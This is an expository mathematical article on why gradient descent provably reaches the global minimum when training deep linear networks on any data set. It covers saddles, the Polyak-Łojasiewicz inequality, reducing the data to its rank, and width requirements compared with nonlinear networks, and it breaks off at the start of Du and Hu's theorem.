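# Global convergence of gradient descent for deep linear networks without assumptions on the training data

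## Deep linear networks and why training them is not a convex problem

A neural network passes an input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and then usually applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to every entry of the result. A deep linear network omits the activation functions. Its output is a plain product of matrices applied to the input,

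$$f(x) = W_L W_{L-1}\cdots W_1 x,$$

and since a product of matrices is itself a matrix, the network computes a linear map however many layers it has. Ordinary linear regression can fit exactly the same functions.

Deep linear networks have few direct uses, but researchers study them because training them is hard in some of the same ways as training the networks used in practice. *On the Global Convergence of Training Deep Linear ResNets* (Zou, Long and Gu, 2020) lists the shared features: the training objective is not convex, errors propagate backwards through the layers, and gradients can explode or vanish. Depth adds nothing to what a linear network can compute, so it can affect training only through optimisation.

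The question is whether gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, reaches the best possible fit, and how quickly. Early proofs that it does required specially preprocessed inputs and carefully chosen starting weights. In *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Du and Hu (2019) proved it without any conditions on the data, for networks with wide enough layers and ordinary random starting weights. Zou and colleagues did the same for a residual variant.

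### The model, the loss and the algorithms

The d by n matrix X holds the n training inputs as columns, and the k by n matrix Y holds their labels, the outputs the network should produce. Every hidden layer has m units, so $W_1$ is m by d, $W_L$ is k by m, and the matrices in between are m by m.

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches a particular set of mutually perpendicular directions. The spectral norm $\|M\|$ is the largest singular value. The Frobenius norm $\|M\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

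The training loss adds up the squared errors over all examples:

$$F(W_1,\dots,W_L) = \tfrac12\,\|W_L\cdots W_1X - Y\|_F^2 .$$

Linear regression minimises the same quantity over a single k by d matrix Θ, and its optimum is the benchmark for everything that follows:

$$F^* = \min_{\Theta}\ \tfrac12\,\|\Theta X - Y\|_F^2 .$$

Let Φ be a minimiser, i.e. a least-squares solution. If every hidden layer has at least min(d, k) units, the network can represent any k by d matrix, so its minimum loss is F*. A narrower layer limits the rank of the product of the weight matrices, which can make the minimum loss greater than F*.

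F* need not be zero. If two examples have the same input, x = 1, but labels 0 and 2, the best prediction is 1 and the loss there is 1, which adding depth or width cannot lower. A linear network can reach the "zero training loss" often described in papers on neural networks only in the special case F* = 0, where some linear map fits every label exactly.

Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and repeatedly moves each matrix a small distance against its gradient, the matrix of partial derivatives of the loss:

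$$W_i(t+1) = W_i(t) - \eta\,\nabla_{W_i}F(t).$$

Here η is the step size. Computing the gradient takes a pass over all n examples, so in practice people use minibatch stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the algorithm draws b examples at random, adds up their gradients and multiplies the sum by n/b. With that factor, the estimate equals the full gradient on average, though any single estimate can be far from it.

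Zou and colleagues work with a linear residual network,

$$f(x) = B(I+W_L)\cdots(I+W_1)A\,x ,$$

where L counts only the hidden layers. Training changes the m by m matrices $W_i$. The input matrix A and the output matrix B stay fixed. With all $W_i = 0$ each hidden layer copies its input, so the signal passes through unchanged and the output is BAx.

### The gradient of one layer

The gradient formula explains most of what goes wrong in deep products, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Let $E = W_L\cdots W_1X - Y$ be the error. Change one layer from $W_i$ to $W_i + H$ and hold the others still. Writing U for the product of the layers above, $W_L\cdots W_{i+1}$, and V for the layers below applied to the data, $W_{i-1}\cdots W_1X$, the new loss is

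$$\tfrac12\|E + UHV\|_F^2 = F + \langle E, UHV\rangle + \tfrac12\|UHV\|_F^2 ,$$

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The middle term equals $\langle U^\top E V^\top, H\rangle$, and the gradient is whatever multiplies H in that term:

$$\nabla_{W_i}F = (W_L\cdots W_{i+1})^\top\; E\; (W_{i-1}\cdots W_1X)^\top .$$

The gradient for each layer is the product of the layers above it, the error, and the layers below it, in that order. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2017) derives the same formula for any differentiable loss.

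The expansion also shows that the problem is non-convex only because the layers are multiplied together. As a function of H alone, the loss is a convex quadratic, so training one layer at a time would be ordinary least squares.

The gradient for layer i contains the other L − 1 layers as factors, so its size is at most the size of the error times $\|X\|$ times the product of those layers' spectral norms. Suppose L = 50 and every layer is a single number w. With w = 0.9, the other layers contribute a factor of 0.9⁴⁹, about 0.006, and the gradient nearly vanishes even when the error is large. With w = 1.1, the factor is about 107, and a step size that was safe for a shallow network overshoots. The residual form is one remedy, since a factor I + W with small W barely changes the length of any vector.

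### Non-convexity with two weights

A function is convex if the straight segment between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. A convex function cannot have a valley that is not also its lowest. The smallest deep linear network already fails this test. Take one input x = 1 with label 1, and two layers that are single numbers a and b (here b is a weight, not the batch size):

$$F(a,b) = \tfrac12(ab-1)^2 .$$

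The loss is zero wherever ab = 1, which is a curve with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both minima, but the loss at their midpoint, the origin, is 1/2. A convex loss would be zero there too, so this loss is not convex.

The gradient is (ab − 1)·(b, a), so it vanishes only on the curve of minima and at the origin. From the origin, the loss falls if a and b move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. The origin is therefore a saddle, which is a critical point (a point of zero gradient) that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. So the loss is non-convex, but every local minimum is global. The overview *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) includes a small linear example with the same features, where the minima lie along two curves.

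Larger networks have more of this redundancy. Multiplying $W_1$ on the left by any invertible matrix $P$ and $W_2$ on the right by $P^{-1}$ leaves the product $W_2W_1$ unchanged. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, use this to show that no global minimum is isolated and that the set of minima is unbounded.

### Which local minima are global

The two-weight example has no bad valleys, and Baldi and Hornik conjectured in 1989 that the same is true of deep linear networks in general. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) proved this for the squared loss, showing that every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a saddle, for any depth and any layer widths. The theorem requires that $XX^\top$ and $XY^\top$ have full rank, that there be no more outputs than inputs, and that the eigenvalues of $YX^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}XY^\top$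 all be distinct. Generic data with more examples than input dimensions will satisfy these conditions, but a data set with redundant features will not.

Lu and Kawaguchi (2017), in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, simplified the proof and dropped the eigenvalue condition, requiring only that X and Y have full row rank. They compare the deep network with a single matrix whose rank cannot exceed the smallest layer width. They show that each local minimum of the deep problem corresponds to a local minimum of the one-matrix problem, and that every local minimum of the one-matrix problem is global. If the network has a narrow layer, this global minimum is the best rank-limited fit, whose loss can exceed F*.

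Laurent and von Brecht removed the data conditions. They proved that every local minimum is global for any convex differentiable loss, provided no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. Suppose the input is narrower than the output. At a local minimum, the gradient for the last layer is zero. If the layers below it send no non-zero input to zero, the gradient formula implies that the single-matrix loss has zero gradient at the product $W_L\cdots W_1$, so the product is a global minimum by convexity. Otherwise, one can alter the upper layers slightly, along directions that no signal from below reaches, without changing the product. Each altered network has the same loss and is again a local minimum, so its gradients are also zero. Comparing these zero-gradient conditions across the altered networks lets one eliminate the upper layers one at a time and conclude again that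 the single-matrix loss has zero gradient at the product.

Laurent and von Brecht give a convex but non-differentiable loss for which even a two-layer linear network has a local minimum that is not global. The squared loss is differentiable, so we can rule out such minima for the networks treated here, whatever the data.

### Why good local minima are not enough

Gradient descent is still not guaranteed to find a global minimum, because not every saddle is strict. A saddle is strict if the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has a negative eigenvalue there, so the loss curves downwards in some direction. The saddle at the origin of the two-weight example is strict. Du and Hu recall the standard result that if all local minima are global and all saddles are strict, gradient descent with small random perturbations escapes the saddles and finds a global minimum.

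From three layers on, some saddles are not strict. Kawaguchi proved this as a corollary of his theorem. (His "three-layer" network has one hidden layer and so two weight matrices. The bad saddles begin one layer later.) The gradient formula makes the reason easy to see. The gradient for a layer contains all the other layers, so if two matrices are zero, every gradient is zero. The second-order effect of moving two layers at once contains all the layers except those two. If three matrices are zero, that effect vanishes as well, and the Hessian is zero. Add a third weight to the small example,

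$$F(a,b,c)=\tfrac12(abc-1)^2,$$

and near the origin the loss is 1/2 − abc plus much smaller terms. There are downhill directions, but the slope and the curvature at the origin are both zero.

All-zero weights are only the simplest case. Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021) classified every critical point under Kawaguchi's data conditions in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*. At a critical point, the product $W_L\cdots W_1$ always contains some principal components of the least-squares solution and lacks the rest. If it lacks a larger component but contains a smaller one, the saddle is strict. If it contains exactly the r largest components and some are still missing, the saddle may be strict or non-strict. It is non-strict, for instance, whenever three of the weight matrices have rank exactly r. These points are dangerous because each is the best possible fit of its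 rank, so training that has stalled at one can easily be mistaken for training that has finished.

Achour and colleagues also trained five-layer linear networks on random input-output pairs with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. They started each run near a saddle, at a distance of about 10% of the saddle's norm. Runs that began near a strict saddle left it quickly, while those that began near a non-strict one typically spent many passes over the data on a plateau first.

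If all L weights in the small example equal s, then in the limit of tiny steps, known as gradient flow, s follows $ds/dt = s^{L-1}(1-s^L)$, which Wendin and Altafini analyse as the simplest case of their dynamics. Growing from s = 0.01 to s = 0.5 takes about 4 units of time with two weights and about 98 with three. Starting from s = 0.001, the times are about 6 and 998. As the starting point gets closer to the saddle at s = 0, the time grows like the logarithm of the inverse distance with two weights, where the saddle is strict, and like the inverse distance itself with three, where it is non-strict.

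Gradient descent can also converge to a saddle instead of a minimum. If the three-weight example starts at a = b = c = −1 with a step size below 1/2, the weights stay equal and converge to zero, a saddle where the loss is 1/2. A random start is unlikely to have this exact symmetry. But Achour and colleagues noted in 2021 that, for three or more layers, nobody had ruled out in general that plain gradient descent gets stuck at non-strict saddles from a non-negligible set of starting points.

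Even a proof that gradient descent almost never gets stuck would leave open how long training takes, because a landscape theorem describes the shape of the loss and does not bound the number of steps.

### What global convergence means

The goal is therefore to prove a stronger statement, that for a specified way of choosing the starting weights and a specified step size, the loss comes within ε of F* after a number of steps polynomial in the depth, the dimensions, the conditioning of the data and the desired accuracy. If the starting weights are random, this should hold with high probability. Requiring a polynomial bound matters because gradient descent on very narrow networks can need a number of steps exponential in the depth.

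"Global" means that gradient descent converges to a global minimum, not that it does so from every starting point. No theorem could guarantee the latter, because gradient descent never moves if all the matrices of a standard network start at zero.

### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality

How can one prove such a rate without convexity? The main tool is an inequality that Polyak introduced in 1963. A loss F satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality with constant μ > 0 if, writing w for all the weights together,

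$$\|\nabla F(w)\|^2 \;\ge\; 2\mu\,\big(F(w)-F^*\big).$$

The gradient must be large whenever the loss is well above its minimum. The second ingredient is smoothness, a cap β on how sharply the loss can curve upwards. It guarantees that a step of gradient descent changes the loss by at most $-\eta\|\nabla F\|^2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\eta^2\|\nabla F\|^2$. Take a step size η of at most 1/β. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
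F(w_{t+1}) &\le F(w_t) - \eta\big(1-\tfrac{\beta\eta}{2}\big)\|\nabla F(w_t)\|^2\\
&\le F(w_t) - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla F(w_t)\|^2\\
&\le F(w_t) - \eta\mu\,\big(F(w_t)-F^*\big).
\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting F* from both sides shows that each step multiplies the gap to the minimum by at most 1 − ημ. Researchers in optimisation call this a linear rate, although the gap decays exponentially. With η = 1/β, getting within ε of F* takes on the order of (β/μ)·log(1/ε) steps. The argument doesn't use convexity. *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) showed that the PL inequality is weaker than the main alternatives previously used to get such rates without strong convexity.

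For linear regression, β is the largest squared singular value of X and μ is the smallest non-zero one. Their ratio β/μ is the condition number κ, so gradient descent needs on the order of κ·log(1/ε) steps. Du and Hu's rate for wide deep linear networks matches this.

A deep linear network cannot satisfy the PL inequality everywhere. At a saddle the left side is zero and the right side is not. In the two-weight example one can see exactly where it holds, because there

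$$\|\nabla F\|^2 = 2\,(a^2+b^2)\,F .$$

The PL constant at a point is a² + b², which is too small near the origin to give a useful rate. Suppose gradient descent starts at a = b = 1/2 with step size 1/2. Both weights grow towards 1, so a² + b² never drops below 1/2, and the curvature along the path never exceeds 2. The rate argument then guarantees that the loss falls by at least a quarter at each step. The first step cuts it by about half, from 0.281 to 0.139.

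The same idea works for the full network, using only the gradient of the first layer, $(W_L\cdots W_2)^\top E X^\top$. If the smallest singular value of the k by m matrix $W_L\cdots W_2$ is at least σ > 0, this gradient is at least σ times as large as $EX^\top$, the gradient of plain linear regression. So the deep network satisfies the PL inequality of regression with μ multiplied by σ². As long as σ stays positive, there are no saddles nearby, strict or otherwise, and this holds for any X and Y.

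The remaining step is to show that σ stays positive while all the layers change. Du and Hu prove that, for wide networks with random starting weights, σ stays above a fixed positive bound at every step. Achour and colleagues later cited this bound as the reason gradient descent encounters no non-strict saddles.

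## Why the data need no special structure and the sample size drops out

The PL argument for deep linear networks works for any inputs and labels, including data sets with repeated examples, redundant features or contradictory labels. With the squared loss, the training run of a linear network of any depth depends on the data only through the matrices $XX^\top$ and $YX^\top$, whose sizes don't grow with n. Du and Hu use this fact at the start of their proof. One can replace any data set with r linearly independent examples that some linear map fits exactly, where r is the rank of X, without changing the path of gradient descent.

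### From n examples to r

Let $\Theta = W_L\cdots W_1$ be the k by d matrix that the network computes at some moment in training. The least-squares solution Φ minimises the regression loss, so the gradient of that loss is zero there:

$$(\Phi X - Y)X^\top = 0.$$

The errors of the best linear fit are therefore orthogonal to every row of X, i.e. to every input feature. Now split the network's error into a part that training can remove and this leftover, $\Theta X - Y = (\Theta-\Phi)X + (\Phi X - Y)$, and expand the square:

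$$\tfrac12\|\Theta X - Y\|_F^2 = \tfrac12\|(\Theta-\Phi)X\|_F^2 + \langle(\Theta-\Phi)X,\ \Phi X-Y\rangle + \tfrac12\|\Phi X-Y\|_F^2 .$$

The middle term equals $\langle \Theta-\Phi,\ (\Phi X-Y)X^\top\rangle$, which is zero, and the last term is F*. This leaves

$$F = \tfrac12\|\Theta X - \Phi X\|_F^2 + F^* .$$

Replacing the labels Y with the best linear predictions ΦX changes the loss only by a constant, so the gradients stay the same. The linear map Φ fits the new labels exactly.

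The second step shrinks the number of examples. The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix M is the trace of $MM^\top$ (the sum of its diagonal entries), so

$$\|(\Theta-\Phi)X\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big((\Theta-\Phi)\,XX^\top(\Theta-\Phi)^\top\big).$$

The inputs appear here only through $XX^\top$, a d by d matrix however many examples there are. Any other input matrix with the same $XX^\top$ would do just as well, and the singular value decomposition supplies a small one. Write $X = PSQ^\top$, where S is the r by r diagonal matrix of non-zero singular values, and P (d by r) and Q (n by r) have orthonormal columns. Set $\bar X = PS$. Then $\bar X\bar X^\top = PS^2P^\top = XX^\top$, and

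$$F = \tfrac12\|\Theta\bar X - \Phi\bar X\|_F^2 + F^* .$$

The new input matrix has r columns, all linearly independent, and the same non-zero singular values as X, so the condition number κ is unchanged. The network now has to fit k times r numbers instead of k times n. For a million examples with 100 features and 10 outputs, that is at most 1,000 numbers instead of 10 million.

One can check the equivalence on the gradient formula for a single layer. The data enter it through $EX^\top = \Theta XX^\top - YX^\top$, where E is the error $\Theta X - Y$. Somebody could compute $XX^\top$ and $YX^\top$ once, delete the examples, and still run gradient descent exactly. (Minibatch gradients are different, because each one depends on the particular examples in the batch.)

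The proof needs this reduction, since the PL inequality for regression bounds $\|EX^\top\|$ from below by the gap F − F*, and with the original data E can be large while $EX^\top$ is zero. On the reduced data the error is $\bar E = (\Theta-\Phi)\bar X$, and $\bar E\bar X^\top = EX^\top$. Since $\bar X$ has r independent columns, multiplying by $\bar X^\top$ can shrink $\bar E$ by no more than the factor $\sigma_r(X)$, the smallest non-zero singular value of X. Therefore

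$$\|EX^\top\|_F^2 \;\ge\; \sigma_r(X)^2\,\|\bar E\|_F^2 \;=\; 2\,\sigma_r(X)^2\,(F-F^*) ,$$

which is the PL inequality with constant $\sigma_r(X)^2$, for every X and Y except the trivial case X = 0. For the same reason, Du and Hu can bound the smallest eigenvalue of their prediction matrix P(t), which governs how a gradient step changes the outputs, away from zero.

### Two small data sets

Suppose we repeat every example N times. The new input matrix is N copies of X side by side, so $XX^\top$ and $YX^\top$ both grow by a factor of N. The rank r stays the same. Every squared singular value of X grows by the same factor, so κ stays the same, and so does Φ. Du and Hu's width requirement depends on the data only through r, κ and Φ, so repeating the examples doesn't change it.

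The scale does change. $\|X\|^2$, the loss and all its gradients are N times as large. The largest step size the theorem allows is proportional to $1/\|X\|^2$, so it shrinks N-fold. The larger gradients and smaller step size cancel, and the network passes through exactly the same weights as before. The initial gap F − F* is also N times as large, so getting within a fixed ε of the minimum takes about κ·log N more steps. These extra steps disappear if one measures the average loss per example instead of the sum.

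The second data set is the contradictory pair from the definition of F*, with its labels shifted to 1 and −1 (the input is still x = 1 both times). Here $XX^\top = 2$ and $YX^\top = 0$, so Φ = 0. A linear network that computes x ↦ θx has loss

$$F = \tfrac12(\theta-1)^2 + \tfrac12(\theta+1)^2 = \theta^2 + 1 ,$$

and F* = 1. The reduced data set is one example with input √2 and label 0, whose loss is θ². Both r and κ are 1, so this counts as an easy data set, and the guarantee is that gradient descent quickly brings the loss down to 1.

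Nonlinear networks cannot get a loss below 1 on this data set either, because any function of x gives both examples the same output. A theorem that guarantees zero training loss must therefore exclude this data set by assumption, but one that guarantees convergence to F* need not. This accounts for much of the difference between the linear and the nonlinear results.

### What the data still determine

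"No assumptions on the data" means that the theorem excludes no data set. Some data sets are still far more expensive than others. Up to a constant factor, the width that Du and Hu require is

$$L\cdot\max\big\{\,r\,\kappa^3 k\,(1+\|\Phi\|^2),\;\; r\,\kappa^3\log(r/\delta),\;\; \log L\,\big\},$$

where δ is the probability with which the random starting weights may turn out badly. The number of steps is on the order of κ·log(1/ε). Three properties of the data remain in these formulas, and all three can depend on the sample.

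The rank r is at most the smaller of n and d. When there are fewer examples than features, r usually equals n, so the required width grows with the sample size. Once n reaches d, the width stops growing through r. The claim that the width is independent of n therefore applies to data sets with more examples than features, or to data whose rank is small for some other reason.

The condition number κ can fall as the number of examples n grows. If the inputs have independent standard Gaussian entries and n is larger than d, the singular values of X lie roughly between √n − √d and √n + √d. This gives κ of about 9 when n = 4d and about 1.5 when n = 100d. The width requirement includes a factor of κ³, which therefore drops from about 730 to about 3.

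The size of Φ measures how steep the best linear fit is. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0) and (1, s), with labels 1 and −1. The exact fit is Φ = (1, −2/s). With s = 1, κ is about 6.9 and ‖Φ‖² is 5. With s = 0.1, κ is about 402 and ‖Φ‖² is 401, and the first term in the width formula is more than ten million times larger. At s = 0 the inputs coincide, so the rank drops to 1 and κ is 1. Φ is then zero, and the required width is small again.

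So exact duplicates do not increase the width the formula requires, however contradictory their labels, while near-duplicates with opposite labels can make it extremely large. For every s > 0, some linear map fits both labels, so F* = 0 and the guarantee is for convergence to zero loss. At s = 0, F* jumps to 1, and gradient descent only has to approach that value. Gradient descent for ordinary linear regression is also slow on the near-duplicates, because κ is large. The formula gives only a sufficient width, and Du and Hu leave open whether gradient descent needs one that large.

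Zou and colleagues' corollary for residual networks with Gaussian input and output matrices assumes that $\|Y\|_F$ is at most a constant times $\|X\|_F$. This assumption only simplifies the width condition. Without it, their general theorem still applies if the width is also at least a constant times $\|X\|\,\|Y\|_F/\sigma_r(X)^2$, so large labels need a wider network.

Earlier convergence proofs for deep linear networks assumed whitened data, with $XX^\top = I$. One can often whiten inputs before training, but this changes the path gradient descent takes, so a proof for whitened data doesn't cover training on the raw data. The reduction to rank $r$ avoids this problem because it doesn't change $XX^\top$.

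### The logarithm of n

The width requirement of Zou and colleagues is an apparent exception. They describe it as independent of the sample size, but the corollary requires the width m to be at least a constant times krκ²·log(n/δ) (and at least about k + d). Under that formula, repeating every example N times increases the required width, although the training run is identical.

The logarithm comes from bounding the loss at the start. All hidden weights are zero then, so the output is BAx, with A and B random. For a fixed x, and given A, the quantity $\|BAx\|^2/\|Ax\|^2$ is a sum of k squared standard Gaussians. Such a sum exceeds

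$$k + 2\sqrt{kt} + 2t$$

with probability at most $e^{-t}$. Zou and colleagues want a bound of this kind for all n examples at once. They allow each example a failure probability of δ/(3n), so that the total is at most δ/3 (a union bound). This means taking t = log(3n/δ), and the logarithm passes from there into the starting loss and then into the width.

Suppose we apply the rank reduction first. The width condition in their general theorem depends on the data only through $\|X\|$, $\sigma_r(X)$ and the initial gap F − F*, none of which the reduction changes. The gap satisfies

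$$F(0)-F^* = \tfrac12\|(BA-\Phi)\bar X\|_F^2 \;\le\; \|BA\bar X\|_F^2 + \|\Phi\bar X\|_F^2 .$$

The last term equals $\|\Phi X\|_F^2$, which is at most $\|Y\|_F^2$. The other term now involves r columns, so the union bound is over r vectors and gives log(r/δ). The original and reduced data give the same training run, so a width of order krκ²·log(r/δ) also suffices for the original data, subject to the same minimum of about k + d. Du and Hu reduce the data before taking the union bound, so their formula has log(r/δ) from the beginning.

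Even the log r appears only because the argument treats the columns one at a time. Given A, $\|BA\bar X\|_F^2$ is a weighted sum of squared Gaussians, so the standard tail bound for such sums covers all the columns together and leaves only log(1/δ).

The correction makes the claim of independence from n literally true, though its numerical effect is small. With δ = 0.01, going from a million examples to a billion raises log(n/δ) from about 18 to about 25.

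### The tangent kernel

The reduction fails as soon as the network has activation functions. For the inputs 1 and −1, both with label 1, a linear network can do no better than predict zero, so F* = 1, and the rank is 1. With the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers by zero, two hidden units can compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, which fits both labels exactly. The loss of a ReLU network depends on the individual inputs and not just on $XX^\top$, so there is no equivalent data set with r examples. Such networks can often fit all n labels, and convergence proofs for them usually show that the loss goes to zero.

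The standard tool for these proofs is the tangent kernel. Consider a network with one output and p parameters, collected in a vector w. Let J be the n by p matrix whose i-th row is the gradient $g_i$ of the output on example i with respect to w, and let e be the vector of n errors. The gradient of the squared loss is $J^\top e$. One step of gradient descent therefore moves the parameters by $-\eta J^\top e$, and to first order it moves the outputs by J times that. Gulcu (2019), in *Stronger Convergence Results for Deep Residual Networks*, derives the resulting rule for the errors:

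$$e(t+1) \approx (I - \eta K)\,e(t), \qquad K = JJ^\top .$$

K is the tangent kernel, an n by n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of $g_i$ and $g_j$. Its eigenvalues are never negative. If they all stay above some λ > 0 during training, and the step size is small enough, the errors shrink by a factor of about 1 − ηλ at each step. This is the PL inequality again:

$$\|\nabla F\|^2 = e^\top K e \;\ge\; \lambda\|e\|^2 = 2\lambda F .$$

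If K is singular, a gradient step leaves some combination of the n errors unchanged to first order, and for some label vectors that combination is nonzero. Gradient descent is therefore guaranteed to converge to zero loss at a linear rate for every labelling only if K is positive definite, meaning that all n eigenvalues are positive.

The tangent kernel of a linear network with one output is also an n by n matrix, and it is singular whenever n is larger than r. Each of its terms has $X^\top$ on the left and X on the right, so the kernel sends every error vector orthogonal to the rows of X to zero. These directions are the same for all weights, and the error in them is the part that contributes F*, so one can discard them before training starts. In a nonlinear network, the singular directions can change as the weights change, so there is no fixed set to discard.

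#### Near-duplicate inputs

Why do the nonlinear theorems require inputs to be well separated? Take a vector with 1/√2 in position i, −1/√2 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Evaluating K on it gives

$$\lambda_{\min}(K) \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\|g_i - g_j\|^2 .$$

If two inputs are equal, their gradients are equal and K is singular. If the inputs are close, their gradients are usually close too, which makes K nearly singular. Then almost any change in the weights that raises the output on one example also raises it on the other, so gradient descent can separate the two outputs only slowly.

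*Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar, 2024) quantifies this effect for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and random Gaussian weights. The inputs can be any points on the unit sphere in d ≥ 3 dimensions. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability the smallest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) is at most a constant times the distance between the two closest inputs. It is also at least about δ²/d³, ignoring logarithms, where δ is the smallest distance between two inputs, with nearly opposite inputs also counted as close.

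The upper bound is proportional to the distance rather than its square because of the kink in the ReLU. The probability that a random hidden unit is active for only one of two nearby inputs is proportional to the angle between them. Those few units account for most of the difference between the two gradients.

With a fixed input dimension, the smallest eigenvalue shrinks as more data are collected, because the points crowd together. For n random points on the sphere, Karhadkar and colleagues place it between about $n^{-4/(d-1)}$ and $n^{-2/(d-1)}$. With 100,000 points, that range is 0.01 to 0.1 in 11 dimensions and 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵ in three. The dimension has to grow at least like log n to keep the eigenvalue from vanishing. For a linear network, training on the same kind of data gets easier as n grows, since $XX^\top$ approaches a multiple of the identity and κ approaches 1.

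#### Counting parameters

The matrix J has p columns, so the rank of $K = JJ^\top$ is at most p. A positive definite kernel therefore requires p ≥ n, or at least one parameter per training example. A network with one hidden layer and one output has m(d + 1) parameters, so its width must be at least n/(d + 1). A deep network has about m² parameters per layer, so widths of order √n can be enough to satisfy p ≥ n.

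Any theorem that guarantees zero loss for arbitrary real-valued labels must let the network grow with n, whether or not it uses the kernel method. The map from the p parameters to the n outputs is differentiable, or piecewise differentiable for ReLU, so its image has measure zero in n-dimensional space when p < n. The network then fails to fit almost every labelling exactly, whichever algorithm trains it. The linear theorems avoid this requirement because their target consists of kr numbers.

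### How wide nonlinear networks have to be

The first proofs for deep nonlinear networks required far more than one parameter per example. In 2018 Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, and separately Zou and three colleagues, proved that gradient descent reaches zero loss on deep ReLU networks. A few months later, Du and Hu quoted the required width as $n^{30}L^{30}$ times a logarithmic factor, which is at least 10⁹⁰ units per layer for 1,000 examples. Du, Lee and colleagues required a width of $n^4\cdot 2^{O(L)}$ for networks with smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. For ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, the early bounds in Gulcu's literature survey include $n^6$ and $n^7$.

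Such high powers arise because the proof needs the kernel to start positive definite and stay that way while the weights move. The simplest way to keep it positive definite is to make the network so wide that each weight hardly moves. A small smallest eigenvalue slows training, which also gives the weights more time to drift.

Researchers have since greatly lowered the powers of $n$. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) compare the main results in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*. They attribute $n^{24}$ to Allen-Zhu, Li and Song and $n^{17}$ to a 2019 refinement by Zou and Gu, both for deep networks trained with stochastic gradients. The table below lists more recent bounds, mostly from that comparison, and omits constants, logarithms, and the dependence on depth and on how well the inputs are separated.

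| Work | Network | Sufficient width | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2020) | one hidden layer, fixed output weights | n²/d | unit-length, separated inputs |
| Nguyen and Mondelli (2020) | deep, one wide layer and then narrowing ones | n² in the wide layer | separated inputs |
| Song and colleagues (2021) | one hidden layer | n^(5/3)/d | separated inputs |
| Montanari and Zhong (2022) | one hidden layer, large output scale | n/d | inputs uniformly random on a sphere |
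| Tsipory and colleagues (2026) | smooth activations, noise added during training | n² with one hidden layer, n³ if deep | separated inputs of equal length |

Montanari and Zhong's width of n/d matches the parameter count up to logarithmic factors, so for one hidden layer and random inputs it can be improved by at most those factors. For deep ReLU networks, Nguyen proved convergence in 2021 with widths proportional to n. Gulcu had already obtained a width proportional to n for deep residual networks with smooth activations, but the proof assumes that J has full rank, which is most of what one would like to prove. Tsipory and colleagues' bound is larger than several older ones, but they aimed for a proof in which the weights need not stay close to their initial values.

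Newer work on generalization still makes assumptions of this type. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves the best possible error rates for deep ReLU networks trained by gradient descent or SGD, but requires the width to be polynomial in L, n and d.

Convergence results for widths far below n exist, but only for structured data. In *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025) proved that about log n hidden units are enough for gradient flow to converge globally on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, provided the inputs are nearly orthogonal. Random inputs satisfy this with high probability once the dimension d is at least of order n². At that dimension, the network has at least of order n²·log n parameters, so it easily meets the parameter-count requirement.

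In their argument, an example makes progress as long as it is covered, meaning that some hidden unit is active on it and has an output weight of the same sign as its label. A random unit meets both conditions with probability 1/4, so all m units miss a given example with probability (3/4)^m. Summing over the n examples, 4·log(n/ε) units are enough to cover every example with probability at least 1 − ε. The starting weights ensure that no output weight ever changes sign, and near-orthogonality ensures that an example covered at the start stays covered.

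This is a union bound over examples, like the one behind the log(n/δ) of Zou and colleagues, but here a change of variables cannot remove it. Dana and colleagues show that log n units are necessary for exactly orthogonal inputs, because an example is never fitted if no suitable unit covers it at the start. They also cite Boursier and Flammarion's result that, with highly correlated inputs, the hidden units can all turn towards a single direction early in training, and the network then fails to fit the data.

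Classification is easier than regression because only the sign of the output has to be right. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) cites a theorem by Ji and Telgarsky for two-layer ReLU networks and the logistic loss, in which the required width grows only like a power of log n. The theorem assumes that the tangent kernel can separate the two classes with a margin, which again rules out arbitrary labels.

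When the labels have enough structure, the width needed for a convergence guarantee does not depend on the sample size n for ReLU networks either. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) studies a network with two hidden units, which can represent any linear function because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. If a linear function generates the labels, and there are at least a constant times d inputs drawn independently from a suitable distribution, then with high probability gradient descent on both layers converges to that function, at a linear rate after a short initial phase. The labels depend on only d unknown numbers, much as the reduced data of a linear network contain only kr numbers.

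## Gradient descent on wide networks with Gaussian starting weights

The PL argument works only if the layers above the first keep their smallest singular value away from zero throughout training. Du and Hu prove that they do when the layers are wide and the starting weights are Gaussian. Their theorem was the first to show that gradient descent from an ordinary random start trains deep linear networks in polynomial time.

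### The network and the theorem

Du and Hu train all L layers of a standard network. They draw every entry of every weight matrix independently from the standard Gaussian distribution, and they put a fixed scaling factor in front of the product:

$$f(x) = \alpha\, W_L W_{L-1}\cdots W_1x,\qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m^{L-1}k}} .$$

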